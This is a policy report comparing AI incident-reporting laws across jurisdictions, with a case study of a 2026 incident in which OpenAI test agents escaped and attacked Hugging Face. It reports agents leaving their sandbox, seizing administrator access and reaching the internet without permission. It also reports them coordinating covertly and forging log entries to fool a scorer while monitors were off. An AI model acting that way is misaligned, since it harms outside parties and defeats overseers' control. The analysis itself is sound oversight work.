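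Complying with one EU law can also count towards complying with another. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants may already comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The software then also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the company's declaration of conformity covers them, but the company still has to test the software for bias.

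In the United States, approaches differ by state, and Colorado has already changed its own. Its 2024 AI Act would have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the Act would also have required many deployers to run a risk-management programme. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to apply. The new law drops the programme requirement and contains no NIST or ISO defence, so a company that built a NIST programme to qualify for the defence will not get it.

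Colorado's new law recognises some other laws. Insurers subject to the state's own rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender that sends a refusal notice under federal credit law need not send a second one if the first also contains what Colorado requires. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

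The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar standard and discovered the violation through an internal review process. Some summaries describe the defence more broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, for example, says that a person is not liable if they substantially comply. But a company that complies cannot use this defence if its reviews never found the violation. If it found the violation through adversarial testing or someone's complaint instead, it would not need to follow NIST's framework to have a defence.

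Few companies may ever need the Texas defence, because most of the bans cover only intentional acts. Under the statute, a disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove intent to discriminate, so a case like the one against Earnest would probably fail in Texas before the company needed the defence. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The defence refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change what qualifies for the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature.

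The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have let a frontier developer qualify for protection from some lawsuits by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). California has a limited form of recognition, in which its emergency services office may accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own incident reports.

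### Whether countries should have the same rules

The usual argument for convergence is that it would cut costs. A company that sells in ten countries would rather write one risk assessment than ten, and it could use the time saved for testing. Kyrychenko and colleagues add that a single decision by an AI system can break several laws and expose the company to several fines.

The case for common rules is strongest for frontier models, because a handful of developers sell the same models everywhere and an escaped model would not be confined to one country. Some American states have already adopted similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to use the same core template. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling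 to, according to the Daily Herald.

A common template also spreads its weaknesses. Like California, the states that copied its law have set no standard for how safe a frontier model must be. Countries with different rules could learn from one another which ones worked. This argument for varied rules is stronger for hospitals, where researchers could compare missed patients under different rules, than for frontier developers, because the same few companies operate under all the rules at once. If Illinois's audits make a developer more careful, its customers in California will benefit too, so comparing the two states would show no difference.

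Conditions also vary between countries in ways that affect safety. At the invented hospital, one urgent patient in ten needed an interpreter, and the model missed 5% of urgent patients overall. At a hospital in another country where one in three needed an interpreter, the same model, with the same error rate for each group, would miss about 7.6%. It would pass the 5% limit at the first hospital and fail it at the second, so a regulator in the second country that accepted the first hospital's result would approve a model that was too dangerous for its own patients.

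Countries could get much of the saving from a shared framework by agreeing on definitions and on how vendors report test results, while each sets its own limits. A vendor of a hospital triage tool could then report its miss rate for each language group in the same form everywhere, and each hospital could calculate the overall miss rate for its own patients.

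## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

Shared definitions would be especially useful for incident reports. At present a company may have to report an event within hours in one country and never in another. Three invented events help to show where the rules differ:

1. A hospital uses an emergency triage system built on a frontier model. The system labels a man with a heart attack as able to wait, and he dies in the waiting room.
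2. A thief copies a frontier model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The theft injures nobody.
3. During a test, an agent finds a way out of its practice network. A monitor stops it just before it connects to the internet.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting rule must specify who reports, which events count, when the deadline starts running and what the report must contain. It must also specify who receives the report, who else may see it, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Deadlines are the easiest part to compare, but a 24-hour deadline achieves little if very few events have to be reported.

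Most deadlines run from discovery. Suppose an agent enters an outside system on May 1 and its developer notices on July 1. Under a 15-day deadline, the authority must be told by July 16, 76 days after the event. Under a 72-hour deadline, it must be told by July 4, after 64 days. The shorter deadline saves 12 days, while better monitoring could have saved two months. There was a similar delay in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which happened in July and which the company detected in late September. Hoefer counts at least three separate clocks in that incident.

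A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it no incentive to look harder for incidents. That is a good reason to combine reporting duties with the monitoring practices in the federal checklist, since each is much less useful without the other.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

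- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The man's death in the waiting room qualifies because the word "indirectly" covers the label's role, which was to delay his treatment, not to cause his heart attack. The interpreter problem might also qualify, even if no patient died, provided that missing those patients far more often than others is unlawful discrimination.

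For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, in this case the triage vendor, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where it happened. Under Article 26, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor and then the authority.

The vendor must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Even if its own inquiry is unfinished, it must report within a fixed number of days of becoming aware of the incident. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects its system was the cause. If the man dies on March 1, 2028, and the hospital tells the vendor on March 3, the vendor must report by March 13. But if it suspects on March 5 that the label caused the death, it must report immediately.

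The fixed limits depend on the type of harm. The right-hand column gives the Code of Practice's equivalent limits for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate limit |
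| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

If the vendor does not have all the facts in time, it may send an incomplete report and add the rest later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

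Medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules in EU law, are an exception. If the triage system counts as a device, the vendor reports the death under those rules, which also allow at most 10 days, and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The death and the interpreter problem could therefore be reported separately under different laws, although one model caused both. An official who saw only one report would not have a full view of the model's problems. A similar exception covers providers of other listed high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties.

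Article 73's start date, August 2, 2026, has passed, but its reporting duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. In practice, the duty should therefore begin when the postponed high-risk rules do, in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The guidance is also unsettled. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers only a draft, dated September 26, 2025, with a reporting template and a request for comments by November 7. The draft includes definitions and worked examples, so a vendor can at least begin to prepare.

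Member states set the penalties for breaching Article 73, which specifies no fine. A vendor with no procedure for reporting serious incidents also breaches Article 17, which carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The duty for the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice gives specific deadlines, shown in the table, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

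In the triage case, this gives the frontier model's developer a duty separate from the vendor's. The developer may know nothing about the hospital, so its 10-day period might start weeks after the man's death. The Code also expects signatories to tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents back to them, which should shorten that delay.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, describes the reports in stages. The first contains the following, as far as the company knows them:

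- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root-cause analysis of why the incident was possible and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, including data on near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). act legal would have expected a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is a fair complaint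 given how many stages the process has.

This staged approach deals with the usual objection to short deadlines, that they force people to write reports before they know what happened. A company that discovers on Monday that its model weights were stolen can report by Saturday which model was taken and when, and can explain two months later how the thief got in.

The legal basis for reporting the stolen weights is weak, though. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach, but such a breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that its guidance is not binding. Signatories have at least promised to follow the Code, but a company that has not signed, such as Meta, could argue that the Act does not cover a theft that injures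 nobody and damages nothing. The Hugging Face case has since raised the same question in practice.

Officials who receive either kind of EU report must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public has no general right to read it. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal doubts whether this will always hold in practice, but compares it with data-protection law, under which companies report breaches without automatically facing a penalty. A general-purpose model developer that fails to report risks the same maximum fine as a vendor that breaches Article 17.

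### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers of any size. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive's copy of the law, any of four events is a critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
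- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The first three require that someone or something was harmed, and only the fourth concerns what a model does. None covers the triage death. The system made a mistake, but nobody lost control of it, and a catastrophe under the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

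The theft of the weights doesn't qualify either until it leads to an injury. Suppose the thief takes them in March and uses them in September to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. The theft becomes a critical safety incident in September, but the 15 days start only when the developer learns of the attack and connects it to its stolen model. The thief would have had the model for at least six months before the developer had to tell the state.

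A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to cause somebody's death but had not deceived anyone, the rule would not apply until somebody was hurt. Most developers would presumably call for help anyway. But the legislature wrote in the same law that timely reports should inform authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and the definition of a critical safety incident excludes many of those risks.

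California's form is also much shorter than the EU's. It must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require it to cover victims, causes or corrections. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

Members of the public, including employees and victims, can also report. The web page for Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal that accepts confidential reports from the public and from developers. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

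The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary, with names removed and figures combined. The office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep frontier developers anonymous, because there are so few of them.

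SB 53's fines of up to $1 million also apply to a large frontier developer that fails to report, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. A smaller developer has the same duty to report an incident but does not face these fines. If a company with $400 million in revenue trained a frontier model and lost control of it, the law would require the company to report the incident but would not fine it for failing to do so.

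New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but shorten its 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Both keep the 24-hour limit for imminent danger. Their reporting duties start on January 1, 2027. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer covered by all three laws will probably prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states, so the faster deadline could become the normal one in California too, though the definition would remain narrow.

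*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy. One of the remaining tasks it lists for California is getting the government enough information about serious incidents. Faster deadlines will not help much with that if developers rarely have to report anything.

### China and South Korea

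China has no single rule for AI incidents. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but set no specific deadline. None of the three invented events involves illegal content.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Most network operators have four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial cyberspace office, and operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report to their own regulators and the police. A leak of a million people's personal data counts as relatively major, and so does a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A frontier model costs far more than that to train, but a developer whose model was stolen would still have its own copy, so it could dispute how much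 it had directly lost.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident, but the country's separate network law gives online service companies 24 hours to report a hack after they learn of it. In both countries, a developer whose weights are stolen may have to report sooner under an ordinary cybersecurity law than under any law written for AI.

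### A definition based on behaviour

The federal key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone is harmed. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the agent's task or to keep people in charge of it. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

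"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not in itself a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts a stranger or moves a machine it should have left alone may cause only a control incident. NIST plans to update its older cybersecurity guidelines, which were written with targets in mind.

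Definitions based on harm are appealing because victims and courts can check whether somebody died. But they delay reporting, since harm may take months to appear and a company may need even longer to trace it to a model. They also make reporting depend on luck. If the agent in the third event had reached the internet and found nothing to damage, its developer would have learned just as much about the failed controls but would have had no harm to report.

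Under a definition based on behaviour, the developer can often decide from its own logs, on the same day, whether an event is reportable. But the definition relies on limits the developer chose. Suppose two companies run the same agent, and only the more careful one forbids it to contact outsiders. If the agent emails a stranger, that company has a possible control incident, while the other may have nothing to report. It helps to include implicit limits, which are obvious without a written rule, such as not breaking into a hospital's systems, but less extreme cases remain open to argument.

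The word "significant" also leaves the company to decide much of what counts, but without a threshold of this kind the number of reports could become unmanageable. If a developer's monitors blocked 200 unauthorised actions a week, an official who spent half an hour on each would need about 5,200 hours a year, or roughly three full-time staff for one developer. That is a small team, but it would spend most of its time on trivial cases, such as an agent trying to open the wrong folder.

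A definition based on behaviour also misses some serious harm. The triage system was wrong and a man died, even though it followed its instructions and stayed within its limits. A country that replaced a harm-based definition with the federal one would stop receiving reports of deaths like his, so it makes more sense to use both.

### The White House process

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. The ten federal practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary. In October 2026 the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began to design firmer measures.

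Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its leaders warned AI companies that late notice, weak corrective measures and avoiding responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

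Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, has the job of building the reporting system. It is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. It would therefore cover stolen weights, which the definition of a control incident excludes when a person steals them. But Stan notes that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what "will not be tolerated" would mean for a company that did not report a problem.

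Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that at a November meeting the task force also discussed getting critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI. Victims, such as a hospital or a power company, would make those reports, which could reveal incidents that no developer had noticed. The law that supports sharing cyber information was due to expire the following month.

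Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, to encourage them to report critical incidents voluntarily. Emergent sells software tools, and its article places a meeting on a Thursday but gives a date that is a Saturday, so the details should be treated with some caution. If the account is right, the advice would not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. Emergent also says the reporting protocols are still being developed, so what would trigger a report, the deadline and the penalty has not been settled.

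California law could make the voluntary federal process enforceable. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal rules in place of California's own, and those rules can come from a guidance document as well as a law or regulation. A developer that chose this option and then failed to follow the federal document would violate California law. However, the federal process would qualify only if it was about as strict as California's rules, and the key practices as they stand probably are not.

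### The three events under each set of rules

| Rules | Fatal triage error | Stolen weights, no injury | Agent stopped before leaving the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Vendor reports within 10 days, or under medical-device law | No | No |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Model's developer reports within 10 days | Within 5 days for signatories; disputed for others | No, though a later report on a related incident may mention it |
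| California | No | No, until it leads to death or injury | Within 15 days, but only if the agent deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | No | No, until it leads to death or injury | Same condition as California, within 72 hours |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Not a control incident | A control incident only if the model copied itself out | A near miss, or a control incident if the agent had already broken a limit |
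| China | Probably not | Probably, within 4 hours, if the loss is large enough | No |
| South Korea | No fixed deadline in the AI Basic Act | Within 24 hours under the network law | No fixed deadline |

Among AI rules, only the EU's clearly cover the triage death, though other laws may also require a report. In the United States, if the system counts as a medical device, the hospital must report the death to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within 10 working days, and the manufacturer must report it to the agency within 30 days. Software that only advises staff may not count as a device, though, and then the death might not be reported to any federal regulator.

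The gap for stolen weights is harder to justify. A developer cannot take the weights back, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. The three state laws let the developer wait to report the theft until somebody has been hurt. A report is least useful by then, because the days right after the theft give the authorities their best chance to find the thief or to warn hospitals and power companies to prepare.

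Whether the stopped agent counts as an incident depends on details that only its developer can see. If the agent had altered its logs to hide what it was doing, the event might count under the state laws. If it had got past one barrier before the monitor caught it at the next, it would probably be a control incident under the federal definition, even though it never reached the internet. An outsider would have to rely on the developer to keep the logs, read them correctly and choose to report.

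## How the rules performed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to disclose that AI agents in one of its internal tests had left their test environment and entered the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No law clearly required OpenAI to report this. It told Hugging Face on the day it realised its agents were responsible, and told the public a day later. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement.

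### How OpenAI found out

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) revealed that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know which model the system used or who was running it. As a precaution, it advised its users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI got in touch on July 17 and, according to its technical report on the incident, did so as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

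OpenAI discovered its own role because the agents had also targeted the company. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so the two companies had been investigating the same event.

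That alert would never have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's network alone. Hugging Face's own work mattered just as much. The company could confirm the match the same day only because it had kept good records and started investigating without waiting for an explanation.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) published its first account. The company said that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. It also admitted that it had turned off some safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, contributed a friendly statement.

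That account did not mention the warnings OpenAI had received since May. The company was still five weeks from finishing its investigation, so it may not have pieced them together yet. It set them out on August 26, in the technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
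- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew of, and testing resumed on July 7.
- On July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face.

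Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several of these signs. OpenAI largely agrees. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though the staff who handled the June alert had identified it.

OpenAI's other explanation is that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. The estimate also assumes that people would have acted on the alert, though they let the test continue after an alert on June 27.

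OpenAI told the maker of the compromised service about the software flaw on July 6, a day after finding the damage. Hugging Face heard nothing for another two weeks. Security teams have had decades to work out how to report software flaws, but they have no such routine for reporting what their own agents have done.

### When the clock would have started

Several dates in OpenAI's account could count as the discovery that would start a reporting deadline. The table applies California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that will take effect in New York and Illinois, as if each event had been reportable.

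| What OpenAI had found | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: test agents misusing an internal service | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: agents with administrator control of that service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: agents responsible for the Hugging Face break-in | July 23 | August 4 |

If the reporting period had started on June 27, the 72-hour deadline for notifying an official would have fallen 11 days before the break-in, and the 15-day deadline a day after it began. That difference matters only if the duty to report covers events inside OpenAI's own network, and no existing law clearly does that. An official might also have read the notice and done nothing, as OpenAI's staff did.

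If the clock started on July 20, neither deadline would have made any difference, because OpenAI had told everyone by July 21.

The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came eight days after it happened. Hugging Face was notified one day after the alert, and publication followed a day later. Eight of the ten days therefore passed before any deadline could have applied, and under a law requiring notice within an hour, Hugging Face would have known at most one day sooner. The alert came almost eight weeks after the late-May warning.

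*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), suggests that many incidents like this one could have longer deadlines, with a simple notice first and the details after staff have dealt with the problem. That seems right for the details, but a victim still needs the notice quickly. Hugging Face spent the days before July 20 investigating an attacker it could not identify.

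### Corrections

OpenAI added dated updates to its July 21 account, so readers can see what changed. On July 28, it said that the model it had first called "pre-release" was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was contacting the services' owners. On July 29, it named the outside advisers who were checking its work, including the security company CrowdStrike.

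Before the first of these corrections, a reader in July could have thought that customers would soon be using the model that led the attack. The correction was reassuring on that point, but it also gave OpenAI a better legal argument in Europe, where the AI Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market.

Containment took longer than the public updates suggested. OpenAI said on July 28 that it had deactivated the prototype. In its August technical report, OpenAI said staff had found another version from the same model family, which had shown little activity, and shut it down on July 29.

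The largest revision came from outsiders. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, though many people had thought it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### The investigation led by METR

That figure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices under an agreement dated July 29. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

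The investigation was originally planned as a single two-day visit. The investigators studied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample selected that way can show what the attackers did, but not how many agents took part. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators believe these contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week they studied. They say they substantially revised their report after each return visit.

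OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Its period formally ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from the last week, starting on July 7. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to it. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators say they know of no other important redaction that the report does not mention.

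Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported criticism of these terms. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it barely touched OpenAI's "organizational failures" and left open what the company knew and when. For reporting rules, that is the most important question. The late-May observation, the June 27 alert and the decision to let the test continue all come from OpenAI's own account. The investigators did not see that account before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

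OpenAI still deserves some credit. It did not have to allow an outside investigation, and it published most of the embarrassing dates itself. It would probably not have invited the investigators back twice to find hundreds more agents if it had only wanted a favourable report. METR and Redwood took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They also depend on OpenAI for access to future incidents, which gives them a reason to keep relations friendly.

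Another weakness, which the investigators acknowledge, is that they relied on AI agents to analyse the material because there was far too much for them to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators checked samples by hand and found errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while. They did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they say they cannot rule it out. The headline numbers are probably about right, since they come from counting messages and transcripts, but the account of why the agents acted as they did deserves more caution.

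OpenAI and the investigators published their explanations of the agents' behaviour on the same day, and the two differed somewhat. OpenAI emphasised that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate.

### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

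The incident caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so only the law's fourth category, on models that deceive their developer, could apply. Arnold and Llerena break this category into conditions that must all hold, and in July they doubted that the incident met every one.

One condition is that the agents used deception to get round OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide anything. The August investigation found that at least 20% of the agents studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. These entries were small trials, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were meant to fool an automated scorer, not a person. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a test's scorer is part of a developer's "monitoring".

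To count under the law, the deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording seems to support them. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a third party.

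Finally, the event must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and almost any improvement in a model raises the risk a little. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Those statements would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

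The case for a mandatory report was therefore stronger on August 26 than on August 10, when Snow gave the state's view, but it is still not clear. The office's position has changed little, and a spokesperson told Mission Local in September that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a company or an official often needs a full investigation to decide whether an event meets these conditions, but a report is meant to supply the information for that investigation. In this case, it took five weeks and a visit from outside investigators to establish whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and the 15 days would have run out three weeks before then.

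Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but it would also have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have asked why the monitors were not running on the most dangerous tests. That could have shortened the eight days, which a wider reporting duty alone would not have done. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for strengthening SB 53.

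The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation of the hack. An event that falls below the reporting threshold can still break other laws.

### Whether EU law required one

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The company's public account of July 21 does not mention this, but KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

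Lawyers and other specialists disagree about whether OpenAI had to file a serious incident report under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that the report was required.

One difficulty is that the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines and replace many credentials. That might amount to serious harm to property, but it would be a new use of the phrase. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a five-day limit for reporting such breaches. If the five days are counted from July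 20, the report would have been due by July 25.

The other difficulty is that the Act may exempt the model that did most of the damage, because it was a research prototype. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. GPT-5.6 Sol fits that exemption badly, since customers were already using it. If the exemption covers the prototype, OpenAI's duty to report an attack by 700 agents may depend on the 5% or so that ran on the released model. A company would then not have to report an incident that involved only unreleased models, even though those are likely to be its most capable ones and to have the fewest safeguards.

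### What the AI Office has asked for

News reports in October said that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The official steps were more limited than those reports suggested, and some happened before October.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their duties on severe risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, did not find the document simple,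 despite its title, "Simple request for information".

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the AI Office's information requests to specific incidents. According to the summary of that story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had accessed three other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies had earlier volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

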